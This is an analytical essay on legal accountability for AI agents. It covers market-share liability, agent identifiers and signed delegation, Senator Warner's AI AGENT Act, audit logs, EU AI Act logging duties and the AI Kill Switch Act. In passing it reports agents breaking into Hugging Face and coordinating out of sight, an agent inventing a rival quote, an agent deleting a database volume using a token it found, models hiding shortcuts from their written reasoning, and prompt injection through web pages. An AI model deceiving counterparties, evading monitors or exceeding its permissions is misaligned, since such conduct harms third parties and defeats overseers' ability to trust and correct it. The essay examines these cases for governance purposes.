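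Market-share liability suited the DES cases because every company made the drug to the same formula, so market share was a fair measure of the risk each had created. AI agents differ too much for that. Suppose lab X has 60 per cent of the market and its agent causes harm in one task in 100,000, while lab Y has 40 per cent and its agent causes harm in four in 100,000. Market share alone would make X pay 60 per cent of the loss. Weighting by failure rates would cut X's share to about 27 per cent and raise Y's to about 73 per cent. A court could use the weighted shares only if both labs had comparable test results, and it would need neither calculation if the victim could find out which lab's agent caused the harm.

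## Agent identity: linking an action to someone who can answer for it

Courts need rules such as market-share liability only when nobody can tell whose agent caused a loss. To sue the right party, a claimant has to learn which running agent acted, who deployed it, whom it was working for and what that person had allowed it to do. In the dispute over the $5,000 varnish order, the seller needs the buyer's name to send a bill. To work out whether the buyer is bound, it needs to know what the buyer had allowed the agent to do. It also needs the deployer's name to know whom else to sue, and the agent's identity to know which records to ask for. A regulator investigating a complaint needs much the same facts.

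### What existing labels leave out

Most requests an agent sends over the internet already carry some kind of label, but none of the usual labels provides all of this.

| Label | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model or program name | Which system the sender claims to be using | Whether the claim is true, and which of many running copies acted |
| Internet (IP) address | Which network the request came from | Who was renting the machine |
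| API token | Which user or device called one service | What the same agent did on other services |
| User account | Whose account was open | Whether the person or an agent was using it |

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifying each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session with its own user and history. They compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance history. People could similarly use an agent's identifier to look up its deployer's name, its documentation and any earlier incidents.

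Instances of the same model can behave very differently, because their users give them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. In the July intrusion into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's findings as reported by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The model's name would be little help to an investigator working out which agent had done what.

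Agents can also start other agents. Chan and colleagues propose linking each new agent's identifier to that of the agent that created it. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and it creates several more agents to make the calls. The phone company stores an identifier with each call, and police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the identifiers might only save time.

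An identifier is poor evidence if anyone can fake it, so it has to withstand an attacker who alters it in transit, forges a new one, or attaches a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures can prevent much of this.

### One order, from login to check

Two proposals, used together, would cover most of the path from a person to an agent's action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user could give an agent limited authority that other people's computers can check. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems that let a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without knowing the airline password. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent could sign its web requests, using a protocol usually called Web Bot Auth.

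Suppose the workshop's owner lets an agent spend up to $500 on the varnish seller's website.

1. The owner logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for people's accounts. The provider issues a signed token that identifies him.
2. He registers the agent with the provider, or the software company does this automatically when he creates it. The agent receives its own token, which contains its identifier and can also list its known limitations.
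3. He signs a delegation record. It contains a digital fingerprint of each of the two tokens, the $500 limit and an expiry date, and it gives an address where a seller can check whether he has withdrawn his permission.
4. The agent sends the order with these documents attached. It signs the request with the software company's private key and includes the web address where the company publishes the matching public key.
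5. The seller's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. It then verifies the tokens and the delegation record with the identity provider and compares the order with the limit. A $5,000 order fails.

A seller that skipped the last step could hardly argue later that it reasonably believed the agent had apparent authority to spend more.

According to Meunier and Major, the signature on the request shows only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is honest or whether anyone authorised the request. Their protocol doesn't cover delegation, so the seller still needs the owner's delegation record.

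The protocol also does not require the signature to cover the contents of the order. In the minimum version, the signature covers little more than the website's name, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on that site with different contents until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent that places orders should therefore also sign a fingerprint of the order, which the protocol allows. Otherwise the signature is weak evidence that the agent asked for $5,000 worth of varnish and not $500.

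Some limits are easier to put in a delegation record than others. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files, websites and payment accounts, from limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report. Ordinary software can enforce a list of permitted folders even if somebody has tricked the agent. Task limits usually have to be written in everyday language, which a model may misread. South and colleagues propose having a model translate the user's wishes into formal rules for the user to approve. But people who are asked for approval too often start clicking "allow" without reading.

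None of this would have stopped the workshop's false quote, because a list of resources can't be used to tell an honest email from a dishonest one. And Web Bot Auth signs only web requests, so the email would not have carried its signature.

The chain gets harder to check when one agent passes work to another. If the second agent reuses the owner's token, the seller sees only the owner. *AI Identity* (2026) describes tokens that avoid this by naming the owner and the acting agent in separate fields. But it finds no widely deployed format that lets a seller verify every link in a longer chain, from the owner to his agent to any agents that agent delegates to.

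### What is in use and what is still a proposal

| Part of the chain | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Login, and limited access for apps | In everyday use |
| Separate identities for agents inside a company | Available from vendors, including Microsoft |
| Signed web requests | In use at Cloudflare, though the standard is still a draft |
| Delegation records that a stranger can check across several agents | Proposed |

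The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted Web Bot Auth as a working-group draft on 1 September, according to the revision history of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The group had aimed to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April. Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, reports that Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, already checks the signatures for its customers. It recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, compared with the draft's limit of 24 hours.

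The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked for advice on a possible demonstration of existing identity standards applied to agents. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration as planned. NIST has released a summary of the responses and is still taking comments, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

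Companies can manage their own agents with existing tools. Consumers' agents are harder to manage because many people give an agent their password. As NIST's *Back to the Future* explains, the website may then be unable to distinguish the agent from the person. Credentials that tie an agent to a consumer are still at an early stage, and people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

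### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 21 July. The bill, which has not become law, would create a federal register of companies that offer agents to consumers. According to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the FTC would keep this register of "trusted AI agents".

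The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft released in June, would cover online platforms with more than 50 million US customers in a month. Users of those platforms could appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as the users themselves. The agent's provider would first have to register with the FTC, which could accept the provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. On that wording, a careless provider might operate for months before anyone checked it.

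Registered agents would owe their users duties much like those of a human fiduciary. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or use the user's data for advertising. It would have to act with ordinary care, keep records, and get the user's specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. The shopping agent that paid more to favour its operator's commercial partner would probably breach the duty not to benefit itself at the user's expense. No contract or terms of service could waive these duties. This would remove a serious weakness of agency law, under which a provider can deny in its terms that it acts for the user.

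The duties formally apply to the agent, but the draft makes the provider answer for them. A provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts as the provider's own. The FTC could then deregister the provider or seek penalties, with each affected user counting as a separate violation. This suits cases where many users each suffer a small harm, because nobody has to prove that an employee intended it. The draft gives users a complaints procedure but no express right to sue.

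The bill does much less for third parties. The agent must avoid foreseeable harm to its user, but a lie that gets the user a discount harms someone else. The timber supplier would gain little, even if the agent's provider were on the register.

The bill also leaves open when an agent can bind its user to a contract and who pays when the agent exceeds its permission. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and whose agent books one far more expensive than expected. The June draft would have a group of federal agencies develop proposals to protect businesses from agents' mistakes, misuse and fraud. Meanwhile, agency and contract law would still decide the $5,000 varnish dispute.

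The bill also doesn't deal with agents that operate a user's own browser, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It has agents enter a platform through a separate interface, where the platform can check their credentials. Amazon v. Perplexity would therefore remain important for agents that visit a website as if they were the user.

### Registering agents more widely

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, proposes a more general system for registering and identifying autonomous agents. Hadfield treats registration as infrastructure on which governments can build other rules. Company registers already work this way. A creditor can use one to find out where to send court papers, although the register doesn't prevent a company from cheating its creditors.

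In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or company. They argue that today's technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A perfect record of the five-step varnish order would give the seller the owner's name and the software company's signature, but the seller would still need a legal rule to decide which of them should pay.

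A general register would need a way to make people use it. Legislators could require banks, phone companies and large shops to refuse unregistered agents, instead of copying Britain's offence for driverless vehicles. This requirement seems easier to enforce than an offence, because a bank can check the register before it moves any money, whereas police would have to find the agent first.

### A responsible person or the agent itself

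The proposals so far use an identifier to find a responsible person or company. The main objection is that the identifier may lead to someone who had little control over what happened. In the workshop example, the chain begins with the owner's login, so his name is the easiest to find. But the software company decided that the agent could send email without approval. If courts stopped at the first name they found, the owner could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. An identifier that leads first to the deployer, and to the user only where necessary, would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a deployer can be a shell company with no money.

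An identifier could instead lead to the agent itself if the law gave agents legal personality, a possibility Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh discuss in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). Like a company, the agent could then own assets, make contracts and be sued. The varnish seller would have a defendant even if no human was at fault, and the owner would not have to pay for a decision he didn't make.

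The seller could collect only what the agent owned. Suppose the software company gave the agent $1,000 and kept the profits from its work. If the agent owed the seller $5,000, the seller would lose $4,000, and the software company would have limited its own liability to $1,000. Legislators could require each agent to hold more money or insurance, but a person or company would have to provide it. Requiring the deployer to insure itself would usually be simpler. Agents are also easy to copy, so a company could abandon one with large debts and start an identical one with none.

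Another possibility is to give agents legal duties without making them legal persons. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes agents as subjects of law in practice, because their conduct either complies with the law or breaks it, whatever their formal status. Kolt imagines a start-up whose agents do its market research, build its prototype and write its investor pitch. One agent may ignore a website's terms, another may infringe a patent, and a third may mislead the investors, all without the founder's involvement.

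In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on autonomous agents. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when users tell them to, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They think this is practical because models can now read and apply ordinary legal texts, so nobody has to translate each law into code. The advantage for use-based rules is that a court could find that an agent broke the law without first identifying a human who chose the act.

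The main objection is that an agent cannot pay damages or serve a sentence, so a duty that rests only on the agent gives a victim nothing. A partial answer is that the duty mostly affects how agents are designed, before any harm occurs. It could also serve as a standard for judging companies, since a company that deployed an agent with no tendency to obey the law would struggle to claim it had taken reasonable care. But the victim would still need an identifier that led to the company. It is also unclear what some duties would mean for software. For example, lawyers could dispute whether the workshop's agent "knew" that no rival had made an offer.

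For now, it therefore seems best for an agent's identifier to point to a responsible company. Imposing duties on agents could make it easier to show what the company should have prevented. Legal personality would be more useful if agents one day operated for long periods with their own money and no deployer.

### Anonymity and control by large platforms

People sometimes have good reasons to act anonymously. A patient may want an agent to ask about an embarrassing illness without naming her, and a journalist may not want a company to know that she is investigating it. Chan and colleagues note that an identifier need not contain the user's name, but a persistent one could let websites track an agent across the internet, much as they track people with cookies. A deployer's private list of users could also leak, or a government could demand it.

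A reasonable compromise could work like number plates, which anyone can read but not everyone can trace to an owner. The varnish seller could see that a known company stands behind the agent and that the order is within its limit, while the company would withhold the owner's name until a court asked for it. South and colleagues describe credentials that reveal only selected facts. Chan and colleagues would attach the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when an agent controls critical infrastructure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) still lists when identifiers should lead to the user as an open question. There seems to be no good reason for them to do so when an agent is only reading public web pages.

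Large platforms could also use identifiers to keep out rivals. A shopping site with its own agent might accept signatures only from companies it favors and call this a security measure. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes independent agents as a possible counterweight to such platforms, because they could find users better deals and help them avoid manipulative designs.

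Warner's June draft has several protections against this. Platforms would have to offer access on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, keep any fees in proportion to their costs and risks, and report each security-based refusal to the FTC, which could overturn it. A certification body could not get most of its revenue from a single platform or agent provider. These protections would cover only large platforms, and a small company cut off from its customers might fail before its appeal was decided. Web Bot Auth also helps, because an agent's provider can publish its own keys without first making a deal with each website, but every website can still decide which signatures to trust.

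### Stolen credentials and agents without identifiers

A thief who uses stolen credentials can make their owner look responsible. Many agents use bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST warns that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The PocketOS agent found its token similarly. Existing standards can reduce this risk by making tokens expire quickly, limiting each to a narrow purpose, and requiring the holder to prove possession of a matching private key.

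These measures don't help if the thief controls the machine that stores the private key, or if an attacker tricks a genuine agent into misusing its permission. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that an identifier should not be the only evidence in an investigation. A court could presume from a valid signature that the named deployer's agent acted, but let the deployer show that someone had stolen the key. Without that chance, a small business could be billed for orders it never placed and have no expert to explain why.

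Some agents will carry no identifier. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave it out, and criminals have good reason to do so. Meunier and Major write that Web Bot Auth is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised". It isn't designed to stop people from leaving out the identifier, and an operator can abandon one web address and start again with another.

A strict rule could also exclude honest people who run their own agents. Under Warner's draft, someone who runs an agent only for himself counts as a provider and would have to register. That may be too much work for a hobbyist who wants help with his shopping. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. They would also let agents without identifiers keep using most services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests.

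Identifiers are more useful where an agent needs somebody's cooperation. A bank can refuse a large transfer from an unidentified agent, and a phone company can refuse to connect the agent's calls, even if nobody knows who runs it. But the bank has to recognise that it is dealing with an agent, which is difficult if the agent has a person's password. An agent with a valid identifier could also buy things for an agent that has none. Intruders don't ask for cooperation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited flaws in its systems, so requiring an identifier at the login page would not have stopped them.

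## Logging: the records each legal rule needs

The timber supplier can use an agent identifier to find the software company whose agent sent the false quote, but then has to prove what the agent did, on whose instructions and with what permissions. Most of that evidence would come from an audit log, a time-ordered record of these details that other people can check. Zweifel-Keegan, who read Ferguson's remark about audit trails as a de facto federal standard, expects companies to need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs would be enough to settle many contract disputes, but some legal questions depend on records that no agent produces.

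### Which record answers which question

| Legal question | Record that would answer it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the act authorised? | The user's instruction, the delegation record and the agent's permissions at that moment | Deployer; sometimes the user or an identity provider |
| Which user's task was it? | The agent identifier and the account it was working for | Deployer |
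| Did a person approve it? | The reviewer's name, what the reviewer saw and the decision | Deployer, or the user's employer |
| Did the agent cause the loss? | The agent's request and the response of the system that received it | Deployer, and the third party or platform |
| Was there a defect? | The model version, settings and test results, and a copy that still runs | Developer and deployer |
| Was the risk known? | Complaints, test reports and alerts, with evidence of who read them and when | Developer and deployer |

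Agent logs help least with proving the state of mind that criminal law requires, because even a complete log of an agent's actions may not show what the company's managers knew. Complaints about invented quotes would be in the software company's customer-support system, and a prosecutor would need to know which manager had opened them before the email went out. At OpenAI, one internal team had seen agents online in late May, so the crucial records are the messages that show whom the team told.

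A defect claim also needs more than a log, because an expert has to rerun the version that failed. If the developer kept no copy of that version, the expert can only test a later one.

### One entry in the workshop's log

The table shows what the software company might have recorded when its agent emailed the timber supplier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 02:14:07; entry 212 of this task |
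| Agent identifier | Agent 7f3a, working for the workshop's account; model version; no parent agent |
| Instruction | "Cut monthly costs by a tenth", typed by the owner on 13 September at 17:40 |
| Permission | Read invoices; send email without approval (the software company's default since 1 March) |
| Tool call | Send email to the timber supplier; full text attached |
| Result | Supplier's mail server accepted the message at 02:14:09 |
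| Human approval | None required, none requested |
| Seal | Digital fingerprint of this entry combined with the fingerprint of entry 211 |

The **time** matters because a person must have the guilty state of mind when he acts. A manager who read the complaints on 10 September and left the email permission on knew of the risk beforehand, but one who read them on the 20th did not.

The **agent identifier** records which running copy acted and which agent, if any, started it. The graphs that Mukherjee and Chang want courts to draw depend on the record of which agent started which.

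The **instruction** field should hold the owner's exact words, since "tell them whatever works" would have put him in a much worse position. It should also hold, or point to, the standing instructions from the lab and the software company. Sometimes the instruction that mattered came from an outsider, such as an attacker who hid commands in a web page that the agent read and followed. Unless the log includes what the agent read, the owner may get the blame for the attacker's order.

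The **permission** field records what the agent could do at the time and who set that permission. In this entry, "default since 1 March" shows that the company chose the setting, which shifts attention from the owner to the company.

The **tool call** should contain the request as the software sent it, and the **result** should come from the system that received the request. An agent's summary is less reliable because an agent can report sending an email that it didn't send.

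An empty **human approval** field is evidence of how the company designed the service. If someone did approve the act, a name alone proves little. An article from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, on the EU's rules for human oversight calls for evidence of who the reviewer was, their authority to decide, and what triggers an intervention. The log should also show how long the reviewer took. If the hospital's clerk approved 400 invoices in an hour, or one every nine seconds, the log would be evidence in the clerk's favor and against whoever designed the process.

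The **seal** makes later changes visible. A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from the data, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different string. The software calculates each seal from the current entry and the previous seal:

seal₂₁₂ = hash(entry 212 + seal₂₁₁)

Anyone who alters entry 150 must therefore recalculate every seal from 150 onwards. The software company could do that, since it holds the whole log. To make such a change detectable, the company can send its latest seal to an outside timestamp service every hour, so that a rewritten log no longer matches the service's copy. The seal still doesn't prove that the software recorded everything in the first place.

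To establish that the quote was false, a court would need entry 212 and the 211 entries before it, which list the invoices, emails and websites the agent had read. If none of the earlier entries contains a rival's quote, the agent almost certainly invented it. The log needs to be complete because if even one entry were missing, someone could argue that it had contained a real quote.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

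*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers have a matching duty for the logs they control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A workshop owner who can see only his chat history would therefore have few logs to keep.

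These duties will take effect with the Act's other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, exempts systems already on the market by then until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Companies replace the models behind their agents so often that many would soon lose the exemption, unless a regulator accepted that a new model is not a significant design change.

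A company that breaks the logging rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains. For small and mid-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The Act is vague about what a log must contain. It requires the recording of events relevant to three purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*, a law firm's copy of the provision, sets out:

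- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified;
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale; and
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

All three concern the safety of the product. A provider could perhaps satisfy them by recording errors, version changes and unusual outputs, without recording who gave the instruction or what the agent had permission to do. Article 12 is more specific only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar list for agents would be more useful to a court than the general wording.

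Six months is also a short time to keep logs that a lawsuit may need. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A rejected job applicant might not suspect that an agent was involved until after the log has been deleted. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can require companies within its remit to keep any data it needs to assess compliance. This helps once the office is interested in a case, but it cannot recover data a company has already deleted.

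The Act's logging rules do not cover most agents. If the bookkeeping agent does not count as high-risk, the Act does not require anyone to record that it emailed the timber supplier.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is still a proposal, would create reporting and preservation duties for the largest developers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass it this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

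The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. Besides keeping the ability to shut a system down, a company would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. Covered incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
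- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

After such an incident, the department could order the company to act, for instance by suspending the system. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its telemetry (technical data generated about the system as it runs). Breaking an order, including the duty to preserve, could cost up to $20 million a day, and failing to report an incident up to $2 million a day.

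Preserving the weights is valuable because experts could then test the version that failed. But the duty begins only when the department issues an order. A company could take 15 days to report, and the department would need more time to decide. Meanwhile, the company's systems could keep routinely deleting old telemetry. It would be better for the duty to start when the company learns of the incident.

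The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could therefore argue that the bill would not have covered the intrusion the bill's sponsors cite, because the agents were taking a test. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so it's unclear whether the exclusion would apply.

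The bill would give victims little direct help. It exempts companies' nonpublic reports from freedom-of-information laws, so Hugging Face would still need a court order to get OpenAI's records. The false timber quote would not count as an incident, because the agent was pursuing the savings its owner wanted.

### Singapore's framework

The most detailed official advice on agents' records is in version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in May 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

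IMDA's recommendations match most of the fields in the sample entry. Each agent should have a verifiable identity tied to a supervising agent, a user or a department. The organisation should record whether the agent acted independently or for a particular person, and what authority that person had delegated. It should monitor conversations with users, calls to tools and the model's reasoning separately, so that it can tell where a failure began. It should also prevent anyone from deleting the record of a failure.

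IMDA treats human approval as something organisations can measure, by tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Organisations may also require a written reason for a high-risk decision. If a reviewer has approved 3,000 actions in a row, the agent may be performing very well, or the reviewer may no longer be reading the requests.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can match its records to the risk. Dayos, a business software company, lets an agent handle about 60 per cent of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The agent records how it classified each request and how confident it was, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposal first for the 30 per cent of requests that are harder to reverse. Auditing a sample afterwards works for password resets because Dayos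 can undo a mistake, but it would have been little use to the timber supplier, which had already cut its price.

### When keeping logs pays

A duty to disclose evidence can encourage a company to keep good logs or to keep none, depending on what happens when the logs are missing. Suppose a software company faces 100 claims of $10,000 each. Complete logs would clear it in 70 cases and prove it was at fault in 30. Without logs, claimants could prove fault in only five.

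| Rule on missing logs | Company pays if it keeps logs | Company pays if it keeps none |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove the case anyway | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| The court presumes the company was at fault | $300,000 | $1 million |

Under the first rule, the company saves $250,000 by keeping nothing. Under the second, its logs are worth $700,000 to it.

American law is closer to the first rule. In federal court, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. If records are lost, a judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that never created the records, or deleted them on a routine schedule before any dispute arose, will usually escape a penalty, and victims may never learn what happened. If Anthropic had kept no records of its hacking tests, two of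 the three organisations that its models entered might still not know about the intrusions.

The EU's product liability directive is closer to the second rule, since a court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence. But the developer has to disclose only evidence "at its disposal", so one that never kept a log can argue that it has withheld nothing. The preamble partly closes this gap by extending the presumption to products that lack the logging functions the law requires, but the law may not require any for agents outside the high-risk category. A disclosure rule therefore works best alongside a separate duty to create the log, with a presumption against any company that breaches that duty.

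Deployers should be able to rebut the presumption. A small deployer may lose its logs in an ordinary server failure, and making it pay every claim that followed would be harsh. It could still offer backups, the other party's records or proof of its usual settings.

### A model's written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can store it. These notes are an unreliable substitute for the missing state of mind because they may not describe what produced the action. If developers penalise a model in training for writing about shortcuts, it can learn to take them without mentioning them. Notes that show no wrongdoing are therefore weak evidence that an agent did nothing wrong.

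Notes that look incriminating should also be read with caution. If the workshop's agent had written "the supplier will not know there is no rival quote", a jury might conclude that the agent had lied. But like the notes of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, that note would show what a person knew only if somebody had read it in time, for instance after an automatic monitor flagged it.

Written reasoning is more useful as a lead. In a test by Google and the Singapore government, described by IMDA, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included personal details it should have left out. Its reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to include all the information it had. The testers could then write more specific instructions. An expert witness could also use an agent's notes to identify a suspected cause,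 then change it and run the agent again to see whether its behaviour changed. Fish and her colleagues did something similar when they replaced their pricing agents' plans and found that prices rose.

That method depends on notes written before the act. An explanation that someone requests afterwards, like the PocketOS agent's confession, is weaker still.

### Records in several hands

In most incidents, no single company has all the relevant records. In the PocketOS case, Cursor was best placed to record the agent's instructions and tool calls, and Anthropic could have recorded the model's inputs and outputs. Railway could record the command that deleted the volume and the token that authorised it. PocketOS knew how the token got into the file. The deletion took nine seconds, so even a small difference between the companies' clocks could put events in the wrong order.

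A shared tracing number would help. The first system creates it and passes it on with every request, and each company stores it with its own log entry. IMDA recommends considering existing tracing standards, such as OpenTelemetry. Contracts should also require suppliers to record the number, because after an accident a deployer cannot get a record that its supplier never kept. IMDA advises organisations to ask outside suppliers for logs of tool calls and access history, and to give an agent less access if the supplier cannot provide them.

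The more awkward problem is that the company holding the log is often the one the victim wants to sue. The outside timestamp makes it harder for that company to rewrite the log, but the company may still hand over only selected entries or claim that the rest are trade secrets. The victim can check those entries against their own records. The timber supplier, for example, has the email and its delivery time, and if the software company's log has no matching entry, the company would need to explain why. A court could also appoint a neutral expert to search the complete log and report only what is relevant.

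### Privacy, cost and the ChatGPT logs

To prove that no rival quote existed, a log must contain everything the agent read. For a personal assistant, that could include the user's medical letters, bank statements and messages from friends who never agreed to have them logged. A thief who broke into the log would get all of this.

A duty to preserve evidence can cover records that users have asked a company to delete. In May 2025, in the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and feared that users who had used it to get those articles would delete their chats. OpenAI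 objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people uninvolved in the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

The order did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers, or businesses whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI said it kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Its duty to save new chats across the whole service stopped on 26 September, after about four and a half months, and in October Wang approved the two sides' agreement to end the order. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, and data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

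Defenders of logging can fairly answer that the order preserved evidence without giving the publishers access to everyone's chats. The objection remains strong because users who delete a conversation expect it to be gone, and a court can override a promise to keep data only briefly.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it, while the AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen treats the six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. A company that keeps logs for longer should be able to explain why.

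Cost is a weaker objection, at least for basic records. Suppose a million users each give an agent one task a week, each task takes 200 tool calls, and each log entry takes two kilobytes. Six months of entries would fill about 10 terabytes, which would cost roughly $200 a month to store at two cents a gigabyte. If the company also kept a megabyte of web pages and screenshots for each call, storage would cost about $100,000 a month, or ten cents a user. Paying people to read the logs would cost far more. IMDA warns that agents produce records too quickly for organisations to extract much from them, and suggests prioritising risky actions such as payments and database changes.

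The same division between actions and content offers a reasonable compromise on privacy. A company could keep the short entries for three years, to match the time limit for claims, and delete the content behind them after 30 days unless somebody complains. It would still have the email's fingerprint. If the timber supplier produced its copy of the email two years later, a court could check that copy against the fingerprint and confirm that this agent had sent exactly that text. But the company would have deleted the material the agent had read, which would be the best proof that the quote was invented. Keeping the content longer seems justified for payments, job applications and other decisions likely to lead to claims.

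The company can encrypt the records it keeps and give one of the keys to an outside custodian, who releases it only on a court's order. Regulators would need faster access in an emergency, such as when an agent is still moving money out of people's accounts. Agent identifiers would make these court orders narrower. The publishers could not say in advance which ChatGPT conversations contained their articles, so Wang's order covered nearly everyone's. The timber supplier has an email with a date and a sender. If it also had the agent's identifier, a judge could order the software company to preserve the records of that one task.
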